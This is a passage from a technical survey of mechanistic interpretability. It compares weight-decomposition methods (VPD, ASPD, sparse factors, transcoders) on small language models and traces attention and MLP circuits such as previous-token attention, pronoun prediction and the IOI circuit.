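If the masks equalled the importance values, both parts could count as unimportant without penalty. Random masks produce an error in this case, but on average it is only a sixth of the worst-case error. The error is zero under all masks only when both parts have importance 1.

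A factorization with a single part that reads along $(1,-1)$ avoids this penalty, because that part is inactive on $(1,1)$ and can have importance 0 there. But if the two coordinates usually occur separately, the part has two unrelated roles. The importance term doesn't favor splitting it, because each input needs one part either way, but the frequency term does. With importances of 1, a part needed at 8 tokens incurs a penalty of $8\log_2 9 \approx 25.4$, while two parts, each needed at 4 tokens, together incur $2\cdot4\log_2 5 \approx 18.6$. Bushnaq and colleagues had seen signs of such double roles in earlier decompositions, where what a subcomponent did depended on whether its reading was positive or negative.

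Masks chosen to do damage can also be too severe. For example, an input might not need 100 subcomponents that each add a little interference, half of them $+0.01$ and half $-0.01$. The interference sums to zero, but removing all the negative subcomponents leaves 0.5. To limit how closely masks can be tailored to particular inputs, VPD carries the values of $r$ over from one training batch to the next and updates them only three times per batch. In evaluation, all texts in a batch share the same values. This favours masks that exploit faults common to many texts.

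### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices together, using 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model.

Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, 9,972 remained alive, meaning their average importance exceeded one millionth. On average, 205 of these (2.1%) had nonzero importance at a given token. An SVD of the same matrices would give at most 18,432 parts. VPD had about twice that many subcomponents available but ended with fewer live ones in total.

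The next table shows how well the subcomponents, without the remainder, reproduce the model. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it had the same loss as the subcomponents.

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
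| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Masks equal to importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The percentages look much worse than the losses because models improve slowly late in training, so even a 0.01 increase in loss is equivalent to losing almost a fifth of the training compute. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that recovered 10% of the compute when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. The two figures are comparable only if both models used their training compute about equally efficiently.

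The decomposition does worse against masks chosen to do damage. This is the KL divergence from the original predictions after different numbers of gradient-ascent steps:

| Steps | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

Uniform guessing would give at most 10.8, so at 160 steps, weakening or removing only the parts that the importance values mark as unneeded makes the model confidently wrong.

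This matters because VPD is meant to let researchers combine explanations of single texts. If one text needs the subcomponents in set $S_1$ and another needs those in $S_2$, a model containing both sets should handle both texts, but only if the extra subcomponents do no harm. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would rule out reasonable decompositions, as in the interference example, and that nobody is likely to choose the worst combination in practice. They don't know how much robustness is enough, but they think much more is achievable.

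### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, and with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several layers. When they replaced all four MLPs, VPD increased the loss less than the transcoders did for the same number of active parts or active parameters.

That comparison favours VPD, which trains on the model's final predictions, while transcoders normally train to match each layer's output. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final predictions too, VPD's overall advantage disappeared. Results then depended on whether each transcoder received the original activations or activations containing errors from earlier replaced layers.

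| Method | Rise in loss, inputs as in training | Rise in loss, other kind of input |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The transcoders had learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors, and they failed when the pattern changed. The best argument for VPD is its stability. Each masked model is the original model with some of its weights scaled down, so it has less freedom to produce the right output through a different computation.

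An intruder test measured how interpretable the parts are. A language model is given several texts on which a part is active and one on which it is not, and must identify the intruder. With five texts in total, random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. When importances below 0.1 were discarded, VPD subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder features and better than features trained on the final predictions.

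### Feature splitting and agreement between runs

Larger dictionaries of features often replace one broad feature with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one feature for each training example, which would reproduce the data perfectly without showing how the model works.

VPD's masks discourage decompositions with redundant subcomponents that a remainder cancels. For example, a decomposition could contain ten copies of one subcomponent, each marked as important in a different context, and a remainder that cancels nine of them. Using only the marked copy would give the right output. But the masks can also switch on the other nine copies and switch off the remainder, which makes the output ten times too large.

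Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times that of the main run. The number of subcomponents active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction quality stayed about the same. The number of active transcoder features, however, grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

They also matched parts between small and large decompositions by the cosine similarity of their write directions. In a transcoder with about 4,000 features, 57% of the features had more than one match in a version with about 32,000. For VPD, the share was 2.7%. The VPD figure is weaker evidence because VPD runs resemble each other less in general, so a subcomponent may have no match.

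Runs that differ only in their random seed show the same problem. Matching each part with the most similar one in another run gives these average cosine similarities:

| Method | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD before training | 0.13 |
| Transcoders trained on final predictions | 0.44 |
| Transcoders trained on each layer's output | 0.81 |

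VPD's subcomponents, unlike singular components, depend partly on chance, so finding one in a single run is not enough to conclude that the model has a corresponding mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. The data are consistent with that view, but also with a training procedure that often stops at a poor solution.

### Decomposing only what a task uses

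Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, and many questions concern only part of its behaviour. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) train the decomposition on chosen target texts and general text at the same time. On target texts, the masks can remove the remainder, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the model's behaviour without it. On general text, the remainder stays fully on and supplies whatever computation the subcomponents don't.

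A few prompts cover only a small part of the residual stream, so without general text, the subcomponents could have arbitrary effects along all other directions. In a test with two prompts, subcomponents trained without general text reproduced the right completions, but removing these subcomponents disrupted unrelated text.

Decomposing the four-layer model for CSS, the language that styles web pages, took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. It produced 1,638 subcomponents, about 90 of which were active at a time. A model made only of these subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but the divergence was 2 or more on every other language tested.

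Vigouroux and Sharkey also applied the method to a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2 small and found 248 subcomponents for the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". If a model has two redundant ways of completing a prompt, training can keep one and leave the other in the remainder. That would be a serious omission in a model with backup heads like those in the IOI circuit.

### Tying each subcomponent to a feature

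In a deep model, a single matrix may affect the final predictions so little that they provide little information about how to split it. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) therefore train each decomposition to reproduce the output of its own matrix. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), also ties every subcomponent to a feature of the residual stream.

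Let $x$ be the matrix's input and $z$ the residual stream vector just before or after the component. A sparse autoencoder computes feature activations $s_c(z)$, of which about 32 per token are nonzero. Feature $c$ switches subcomponent $c$ on or off:

$$\hat y = \sum_{c:\,s_c(z)>0} (v_c^\top x)\,u_c.$$

Training minimizes

$$\|Wx-\hat y\|^2 + \|z-D\,s(z)\|^2,$$

where $D$ turns the features back into a stream vector. The first term makes the active subcomponents reproduce the matrix's output, and the second makes the switches describe the stream. Unlike VPD, ASPD doesn't require the subcomponents to add up to $W$, and it doesn't test whether inactive ones can be removed in any combination.

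If a subcomponent's switch and its read direction use the same vector, the method becomes a transcoder for a single matrix. Cao and colleagues also tested this version, as well as VPD with and without the local target. The table gives the scores on the intruder test, where chance is again 0.20.

| Matrix | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD | VPD with local target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, MLP input, layer 0 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
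| Gemma-2-2B, MLP output, layer 13 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-3-8B, attention output, layer 17 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

ASPD remains readable in a model with 8 billion parameters, while VPD is at or near chance in both larger models. VPD's subcomponents in Gemma were also highly redundant. The tokens that activated two of them overlapped by 44% on average, compared with 3% for ASPD.

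A subcomponent can be active on a coherent set of texts and still write something unrelated to them. To check for this, Cao and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each matrix's output and found the feature that each subcomponent affected most. A language model then rated how well the subcomponent and the feature matched in meaning, from 1 to 3. ASPD beat random pairings by 1.02 points in GPT-2, 0.30 in Gemma and 0.61 in Qwen. VPD's margins were 0.31, $-0.02$ and 0.17. Removing ASPD subcomponents from the weights also changed the intended features more selectively than removing random ones, which was not true of VPD.

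Cao and colleagues, who designed ASPD, ran this comparison on only one matrix per model, whereas VPD was built to decompose all of a model's matrices together. They also gave the importance term the same weight in all three models, though Bushnaq and colleagues describe this weight as one of the settings that most need tuning. Cao and colleagues also tried a version that adjusted the weight automatically, with similar results.

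Ignoring importances below 0.1, as Bushnaq and colleagues do, raises VPD's score in GPT-2 from 0.37 to 0.53, about level with the transcoder. In Gemma and Qwen it reaches only 0.22 and 0.26. The comparison is good evidence that VPD doesn't work on single matrices of larger models without further development, but it doesn't test a joint decomposition of Gemma or Qwen.

ASPD lacks VPD's protection against feature splitting because it does not penalize narrow, overlapping subcomponents. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this protection is valuable, but adding a random-mask test to their transcoder lowered its intruder score from 0.54 to 0.18 in GPT-2 and from 0.60 to 0.22 in Qwen.

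### Factors made mostly of zeros

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, do without both an importance network and a feature dictionary. They approximate $W$ by a fixed sum of rank-one parts whose read and write vectors contain many zeros:

$$\min_{u,v}\ \mathbb{E}\,\Big\|Wx-\sum_i u_i v_i^\top x\Big\|^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i\big(\|u_i\|_0+\|v_i\|_0\big)\le K,$$

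where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts nonzero entries. An algorithm from model compression holds the read vectors fixed while it improves the write vectors, then does the reverse, and repeats. The standard version has no more parts than the matrix's smaller dimension, so it gives up the freedom to exceed the rank. In return, each part connects to fewer inputs and outputs.

The sparse method's main advantage is that it needs little text. For one MLP output matrix in GPT-2 small, Yan and colleagues used 16,384 tokens and half as many nonzero weights as the original, and the model's loss rose by 0.0009. Transcoders needed about 2 million tokens for a similar result, and a version of VPD with a local target needed 4 million. VPD with its original target never came close enough for a fair comparison, even after 1.6 billion tokens. The sparse method also worked on one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, where it left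 the loss practically unchanged using 2,048 tokens.

Errors accumulate when every matrix is replaced. Replacing all 48 weight matrices in GPT-2's layers, with about 68% fewer nonzero weights, gave a loss of 3.90. Training the remaining values lowered the loss to 3.44, about the same as an equally sparse model trained from scratch. The two steps took 21 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for the sparse model. But after this extra training, the factors no longer simply approximate GPT-2's original weights, so a mechanism found in them needs to be checked in the original model.

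The method can also run without any text, by minimizing $\|W-\sum_i u_iv_i^\top\|_F$. With a quarter as many nonzero weights as the original matrix, this version had a lower relative error than the version fitted to real inputs (0.366 compared with 0.415), but it preserved the model's predictions less well. The Frobenius norm has the same weakness here as in composition scores, because it does not discount directions that the model rarely uses.

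Yan and colleagues found that tasks needed fewer nonzero weights with this method than with transcoders, VPD or an exact SVD. Part of the difference from the SVD comes from how they count, since each singular component of the GPT-2 matrix normally has 3,840 nonzero weights, while an average sparse part has 1,536. Zeros on the neurons' side are more meaningful than zeros on the stream's side, because the stream's coordinates are largely arbitrary and rotating the stream would fill its zeros in.

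There is limited evidence that the parts can be interpreted. Yan and colleagues inspected six parts that ranked highly on a number-comparison task and linked four of them to numbers, quantities or measurements. They note that a different objective, text sample or starting point can produce different parts.

### Local output or final predictions

ASPD and the sparse method are trained to reproduce a matrix's output, while VPD is trained to preserve the model's predictions. Matching a local target such as a matrix's output gives a stronger training signal, but it also rewards reproducing output that no later component uses. Bushnaq and colleagues object to this because some of that output is only interference between features. One of the original reasons for training a factorization was also to choose parts by their effect on the model, which a local target doesn't do.

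The two targets may not differ much in small models. VPD's error in reproducing internal activations was 0.41 in the four-layer model, compared with 0.33 when Bushnaq and colleagues trained for that directly. A local target seems to help in larger models. When Cao and colleagues ignored importances below 0.1, adding one raised VPD's intruder score from 0.22 to 0.38 in Gemma and from 0.26 to 0.34 in Qwen, but lowered it from 0.53 to 0.41 in GPT-2 small. They tested only one matrix in each model, so the difference between models could also come from the type of matrix or its depth.

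## Tracing circuits between learned weight components

Explaining a behaviour with learned subcomponents requires knowing which subcomponents affect which others. Bushnaq and colleagues traced these connections in their four-layer model, and Cao and colleagues did so in GPT-2 small, where the results can be compared with the known IOI circuit. Both groups still multiply one subcomponent's write direction by another's read direction, but they also account for when the two are active.

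### Pairs of query and key subcomponents

VPD decomposes the query weights of a layer's six heads as one matrix. A query subcomponent reads the stream along one direction $v_c$ and writes a vector $u_c$ with 128 coordinates for each head. Let $u_c^h$ be the block that belongs to head $h$. Key subcomponents work the same way. If we multiply out the query and key for tokens at distance $n = i - j$, leaving aside the remainder and the fixed scaling, we get

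$$\text{score}^h_{ij} = \sum_{c,c'} (v_c^\top x_i)\,\big(u_c^{h\top} R_n^\top\, u_{c'}^h\big)\,(v_{c'}^\top x_j),$$

where $c$ runs over query subcomponents, $c'$ over key subcomponents, and $R_n$ is the rotary rotation. Each term is the data-dependent interaction strength of one pair.

A query subcomponent can interact with any number of key subcomponents, unlike a singular direction. The read directions are the same at every distance, and only the scalar coefficient between them changes.

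To compare pairs without a prompt, Bushnaq and colleagues define the static interaction strength

$$s_c\, s_{c'}\,\|v_c\|\,\|v_{c'}\|\; u_c^{h\top} R_n^\top\, u_{c'}^h.$$

The measure includes the vector lengths because doubling $u_c$ and halving $v_c$ gives the same subcomponent. It includes the signs $s_c$ and $s_{c'}$ because flipping both vectors also leaves the subcomponent unchanged. Each sign is that of the subcomponent's average reading on tokens where the subcomponent is causally important, so computing the measure requires some data. The strengths are also standardized within each head, since every head has its own softmax.

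Vigouroux and Sharkey found that the write vectors of query and key subcomponents vary more between training runs than most, and suspect that the query and key vectors sometimes rotate together. A joint rotation that preserves every attention score also preserves every interaction strength, so the strengths may be more reliable than the vectors.

### Attention to recent tokens

Layer 1, the second of the four layers, has 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, or 720 pairs. The largest query subcomponent, q:316, is causally important on 96.7% of tokens, and the largest key subcomponent, k:329, on 99.8%. These two interact strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at longer ones. The pattern is clearest in head 1.1, which puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, but it also appears in other heads in the layer.

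Since both subcomponents are active almost everywhere, the rotation makes the pair favour recent tokens whatever the words are.

Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponents one at a time and measured average attention at each distance. Removing q:316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that normally attend there, while removing any other subcomponent had no distinguishable effect. This test removes everything q:316 does, including its interactions with keys other than k:329. A narrower test, which subtracts only the term for q:316 and k:329 from the scores, also destroys the attention to recent tokens. Readers can try the narrower test on sample prompts in Goodfire's *Interpreting LM Parameters*, the interactive version of the paper.

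The heads could still be moving different information. To check, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subspaces that the heads' OV matrices read from and write to, giving more weight to directions along which the activations vary. The read subspaces overlapped about as much as random subspaces or slightly less, and the write subspaces overlapped about as much as random or slightly more. Overlap this close to random suggests that the heads mostly don't duplicate each other. Several heads that attend to the same token can together carry more than one head's 128 dimensions.

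The same query subcomponent, q:316, also takes part in a second behaviour. Its interaction with k:119 is strongest at longer distances. Subcomponent k:119 is important on 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets, newlines and some common words. In this behaviour, the heads attend to the last syntactic boundary. Head 1.4 can attend to boundaries many tokens back, while heads 1.0 and 1.5 attend to those a few tokens back.

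### A detector for "it is" and "there is"

Query subcomponent q:308 reads strongly on linking verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remain", but it is usually causally important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. In "she was", it reads just as clearly on "was" but makes no difference.

This follows from the pair formula. Suppose q:308 has a reading of 3 at "is", a key subcomponent for "it" has a reading of 2 at "it" and 0 at "she", and the product of the two subcomponents in some head is 1. The pair then adds 6 to the score for "it" and nothing to the score for "she". Removing the query subcomponent therefore doesn't change the score for a token without a matching key.

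Two key subcomponents match q:308, mainly in head 1.3 and to a lesser extent in head 1.5. k:218 responds to "it", while k:485 responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Although both respond to "it", only k:218 produces attention to that word in "make it probable". Four value subcomponents are especially likely to be important alongside either key subcomponent, and a fifth alongside k:485 only.

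The detector is crude, since a verb late in a text can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The evidence is also weaker than for recent tokens because it comes from readings, importance values and interaction strengths rather than from removing these pairs.

### Is a head the right unit?

These cases count against treating a head as a single mechanism. Head 1.1 contributes to attention to both recent tokens and syntactic boundaries, and each of these behaviours involves several heads. A composition score for head 1.1 would mix the two behaviours and miss what other heads contribute. If previous-token attention in GPT-2 small is also spread across several heads, that would help explain why freezing head 4.11 alone does so little damage.

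However, VPD's training favours subcomponents that span heads, because one subcomponent serving six heads incurs the importance penalty once, while six separate ones incur it six times. Subcomponents can be merged only if the heads read along the same direction, so a merged subcomponent does reflect something in the weights. But six heads that independently did the same thing would look the same as one computation spread across six heads. Nearly all subcomponents in the layer have some weight in every head, which Bushnaq and colleagues call weak evidence. The detector's query subcomponent, by contrast, has most of its weight in two heads.

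VPD separates mechanisms by when the model needs them, so Bushnaq and colleagues expect it to struggle if many circuits in a layer are in use at every token.

### Attribution graphs

To follow a computation through all four layers, Bushnaq and colleagues draw a graph for each prompt, with subcomponents as nodes. If $a_c = v_c^\top x$ is the reading of subcomponent $c$, the connection from an earlier subcomponent $c'$ has strength

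$$\mathrm{attr}(c' \to c) = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{*} a_{c'}\, g_{c'}.$$

The star means the derivative ignores routes through other subcomponents, so it covers only the direct effect. If the residual stream is the only link between the two subcomponents, the derivative is just $v_c^\top u_{c'}$, apart from normalization. The derivative holds only near the current input if the link passes through an attention pattern or an MLP's nonlinearity.

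Even a short prompt activates hundreds of subcomponents, most of them irrelevant to any one prediction. The researchers therefore kept the subcomponents fixed and trained new importance values for a single prompt, aiming to keep the probability of one chosen token high while marking as few subcomponents as possible as important. One version of this training used random and deliberately damaging masks, as in VPD's training. The other used the importance values themselves as the masks, which is much less demanding.

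### Predicting "her"

In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The table shows the probability of the correct pronoun under different masks, including for the same sentence about a prince.

| Prediction | Pruned with | Subcomponents | Original model | Importance as masks | Random masks | Damaging masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "her" | Damaging masks | 150 | 0.586 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
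| "her" | Importance as masks | 6 | 0.586 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| "his" | Damaging masks | 160 | 0.512 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

The six subcomponents form two paths, which match the two strongest paths in the larger graph almost exactly. The first starts at "princess", where two subcomponents of the layer-0 MLP respond to female words, among other things. A value subcomponent in layer 3 reads their output, and an output subcomponent writes it at "lost". Removing this output subcomponent from the original model changes the top prediction to "his". The query and key involved are active almost everywhere, so the information moves as part of general attention to the previous token. The second path starts at "lost" and runs through the layer-2 MLP, where it raises the probability of a pronoun.

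The "princess" graph has 150 subcomponents, 95 of which also appear at the same positions in the "prince" graph. The six-subcomponent version of the "prince" graph predicts "his" even when given the "princess" prompt. This result and the effect of removing the output subcomponent suggest that the model defaults to "his" unless something signals a woman.

The small graph predicts "her" for "The lady lost her crown", but it fails completely under damaging masks, because its six subcomponents are enough to promote "her" but not to keep other computations from promoting something else. A researcher who saw only this graph could easily mistake it for the whole explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that many published circuits, which were found with masks that nobody tested in this way, may also be incomplete.

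The researchers also treat it as a warning sign when a pruned graph does better than the model. By that standard, the large graphs are suspect too, since they raise the model's probabilities of 0.586 and 0.512 to 1.000 when the importance values are used as masks. This can happen because the training objective rewards a higher probability for the chosen token, even above the model's own. Matching the model's full distribution at that position, an alternative the researchers mention, would remove the incentive. The damaging masks are also fairly mild, since they are found with only four steps of gradient ascent.

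### Closing a bracket

For the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing ">" a probability of 0.547. The graph has 158 subcomponents, many of them specialized in brackets and other delimiters. Removing one MLP output subcomponent in layer 3 from the original model lowers the probability to 0.158, removing one in layer 2 lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The model then favours other delimiters, so it still predicts a closing delimiter but has lost the information about which one.

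Information about the opening bracket reaches "v" through attention in several layers. In layer 1, the graph contains q:316 with both k:329 and k:119, the pairs for recent tokens and syntactic boundaries. Their output helps trigger queries in layer 2 that look for an opening delimiter, an instance of Q-composition. Removing the graph's layer 1 attention output subcomponents at "v" from the original model reduces the probability to 0.015, and removing those in layer 2 reduces it to 0.02. In layer 3, removing all but one reduces it only to 0.498. The remaining one seems to act as a constant that sets the general scale of activations, and removing it ruins the prediction.

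The choice of masks also affects which subcomponents appear necessary. When the researchers removed the layer-1 output subcomponents from the pruned graph, the probability fell to 0.021 under damaging masks but stayed at about 1.000 when the importance values were used as masks. The second result would suggest that layer 1 is unnecessary, but the original model clearly needs it. Pruning with the importance values as masks leaves only 14 subcomponents, and that graph also fails under damaging masks.

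### What an attribution graph leaves out

Bushnaq and colleagues stress that nobody can calculate the model's output from an attribution graph alone, because an edge records how much one reading influenced another on one prompt but not the function that connects them. They have begun to study how subcomponents interact inside MLPs. Early results suggest the interactions are simpler than they could be, but this is far from settled.

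Derivatives can also badly underestimate an influence when attention is nearly all on one token. Suppose a head can attend to two tokens whose scores are equal except that an earlier component adds 7 points to one of them. The attention weight on that token is 0.999, and removing the component would lower it to 0.5. The derivative of the weight with respect to the score is only about 0.0009, so multiplying it by the 7-point contribution gives an influence of about 0.006. Integrated gradients, which ACC++ uses for attention weights, would give the full difference of 0.499.

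### Editing a subcomponent by hand

If a subcomponent does only one job, changing its write direction should change how the model does that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons such as ":)". Six subcomponents in the output matrix of the layer-2 MLP respond specifically to an emoticon's first character. They replaced the write vector of one of these with a multiple of the unembedding vector for "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The multiple had to be negative because the subcomponent's reading is negative on these tokens.

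The edit worked, but it had side effects. The researchers measured these as the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, first on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon and then on all text where the subcomponent wasn't important. For comparison, they trained a small low-rank update (LoRA) of the same matrix to do the same job:

| Method compared with the hand edit | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects on all other text |
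|---|---|---|
| LoRA trained on 10 examples | Smaller | Larger |
| LoRA trained on 947 examples | Smaller | Smaller |

So with enough examples, ordinary training does better. Bushnaq and colleagues call their case cherry-picked and note that another layer follows the edited one, which may cause some of the side effects. The comparison also uses the edited subcomponent to identify emoticons, both to train the LoRAs and to measure success, so it doesn't show how either method handles emoticons the subcomponent misses.

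Vigouroux and Sharkey made a more demanding edit in their 12-layer model. They chose one pair of subcomponents in layer 9's value matrix and another in its MLP output matrix. Each pair had one subcomponent specific to "import numpy as" and one specific to "import pandas as". They swapped the write directions within each pair, rescaled them to allow for different readings, and left the read directions unchanged. The model then completed the first phrase with "pd" and the second with "np", including in ordinary code. On most other text the KL divergence stayed below 0.1, even where the model predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons.

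The decomposition's training never rewarded this outcome, and Vigouroux and Sharkey tried only these pairs, so the result is good evidence that the read and write directions are meaningful. But short memorized phrases are an easy case. An edit can also miss a backup mechanism. A sign of this would be a subcomponent whose removal matters in the extracted circuit but not in the full model. They found little sign of this for the two import phrases, but some for their CSS decomposition.

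### Weighting a connection by joint activity

Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small with ASPD, using 6,144 subcomponents for each. To rank connections, they average over a large body of text:

$$\mathrm{Interact}(c_1,c_2) = \mathbb{E}\big[g_{c_2}\,g_{c_1}\,(v_{c_1}^\top x)\big]\; u_{c_1}^\top v_{c_2}.$$

The inner product on the right depends only on the weights. The average on the left measures how strongly the first subcomponent reads when both are active. If both are active on the same 1% of tokens, with an average reading of 5 on those tokens and an inner product of 0.4, the score is 0.02. If they are never active together, the score is zero however well their directions match, whereas a composition score would be the same in both cases.

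The average can also hide real connections because positive and negative readings cancel. A second problem arises for queries and keys, where the inner product is between two write vectors within a head. The average requires both to be active at the same token, but attention usually connects different tokens. For a particular prompt, Cao and colleagues avoid both problems by using the actual readings at the relevant positions.

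### The IOI circuit in finer detail

They applied this to the sentence about Mary and John, starting from the heads already known to matter. The table shows some of the output subcomponents they found and where each has a strong effect. The descriptions are based on texts where the subcomponents are active.

| Head | Output subcomponent | Description | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 224 | Repeated names and tokens | Values of 8.6 |
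| 4.11 | 5690 | Token after a name | Values of 5.5 |
| 5.5 | 228 | Induction on names | Values of 8.6 |
| 8.6 | 223 | Suppresses certain names | Queries of 9.6 and 11.10 |
| 8.6 | 260 | Promotes male pronouns | Queries of 9.6 and 11.10 |
| 8.6 | 6080 | Next token is a name | Queries of 9.6 and 11.10 |
| 9.6 | 3796 | Next token is a female name | Output |

Separate tests supported several descriptions. For example, Cao and colleagues gave the model random tokens followed by the same tokens in a new order. Among subcomponents that read substantially from head 3.0, number 224 had the largest difference in activity between the second half and the first.

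Value subcomponents 101 and 2861 of head 8.6, which receive these signals, respond to names and pronouns, and more strongly to repeated ones. The Projection Kernel did not include the path from head 3.0 into the values of 8.6 among its strongest connections. However, the rankings here cover only the subcomponents of head 3.0, so they show which part of that head contributes most to 8.6, but not that the path would stand out in a search of the whole model.

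To test the S-inhibition step, Cao and colleagues deleted a query subcomponent for prepositions and a key subcomponent for names from the weights of head 8.6. The head's attention from the final "to" to the second "John" fell substantially. A similar deletion in head 5.5 removed its induction pattern. They recalculated only each edited head's attention, so the results don't show how much the deleted subcomponents matter to the choice of "Mary".

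The descriptions also fit poorly with earlier findings. Merullo and colleagues found that the signal from the S-inhibition heads mostly encodes which position to avoid, whereas the subcomponents here seem to concern names and gender. The single test sentence has one male and one female name, so gender is enough to tell them apart. Testing two male names, or reordered versions of the sentence, would show whether the model still relies on the same subcomponents.

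The decomposition describes some parts of the circuit only coarsely. Head 5.5 has a subcomponent for a token after any name but none for a token after "John", and head 9.6 has none specific to "Mary". Many subcomponents seem to represent a token after a name, yet only a few matter in this circuit. Cao and colleagues don't know whether this is feature splitting or whether the others have narrower meanings. In head 8.6, the output subcomponent with the largest estimated effect on the answer promotes female pronouns. The researchers also can't explain why it contributes little to the name movers' queries.

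### From news organizations to news

The same method can trace a change of meaning inside an MLP. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, input subcomponent 2535 responds to text about NBC, ABC and Fox, and reads features for news organizations from the residual stream. Its strongest interaction is with output subcomponent 3885, which is active in broader news contexts and writes towards features for news, papers and tabloids. The layer appears to map information about particular news organizations to the general topic of news.

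This is weaker evidence than the attention paths, because the score ignores the GELU function between the two subcomponents. It multiplies what one subcomponent writes before GELU by what the other reads after it. Raising a neuron's input from −3 to −1, for example, counts as an increase of 2, but the neuron's output falls by about 0.15.

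## Weights between dictionary features, and the problem of interference

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders learn a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at any token. These features can replace heads and neurons as the units that read from and write to the residual stream. Each feature's encoder vector is its read direction, and its decoder vector is its write direction.

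### From one feature to the next

A transcoder imitates an MLP layer with a much wider one of the same form:

$$\mathrm{TC}(x) = \sum_i a_i\,w_i + b, \qquad a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(r_i^\top x + b_i).$$

Training penalizes the sum of the activations $a_i$, so most of them are zero on any given input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, worked out how to trace circuits with these features. Apart from normalization, feature $i$ directly adds $a_i V_{ij}$ to the input of a later feature $j$ at the same token, where

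$$V_{ij} = r_j^\top w_i.$$

Like the virtual weight between two neurons, this one does not depend on the text, but features are usually easier to interpret than neurons. If the path goes through an attention head, the product becomes $r_j^\top W_{OV}\,w_i$, multiplied by the head's attention weight on that text.

With sparse autoencoders, the effect of one feature on another across an MLP depends on the layer's Jacobian, which varies with the text, so no fixed weight connects them. An experiment on one sentence can show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but not whether it always does, or whether an English surname would also activate that feature. A transcoder replaces the MLP's neurons with features whose connections are fixed.

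The same product with the token embeddings, $W_E^\top r_i$, shows which tokens directly activate a feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are mostly endings of Polish and other European surnames. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder features.

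### Why large weights can be accidental

A dictionary has far more features than the stream has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. With $d = 768$, the cosine between two random unit vectors has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. About 0.56% of pairs have a cosine above 0.1 in absolute value, which is 2.8 standard deviations from zero. If 30,000 earlier features write to the stream, a feature that reads from it has roughly 170 accidental connections this large. A real connection with a cosine of 0.12 would rank behind about 26 accidental ones.

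The model can still work despite this interference because few features are active at once. If 30 features are active with strength 1, the sum of their accidental contributions to a reader has a standard deviation of only $0.036\sqrt{30} \approx 0.2$. With all 30,000 active, it would be 6.2. A researcher examining the weights sees all 30,000 connections, including those between features that never occur together.

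Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note, call the accidental connections interference weights. Their simplest model stores features in fewer dimensions and then recovers them:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

With three features at 120° in a plane, $W^\top W$ has ones on the diagonal and $-0.5$ everywhere else. If only the first feature is active, the model computes $(1, -0.5, -0.5)$, and ReLU removes the errors. If the first two are both active, the off-diagonal weights reduce each to half strength. These weights are never useful, though ReLU can make them harmless.

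In two separately trained models with 100 features in 20 dimensions, the real weights were clearly positive, while the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other. When a model had to learn a more complicated circuit, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size threshold could separate them.

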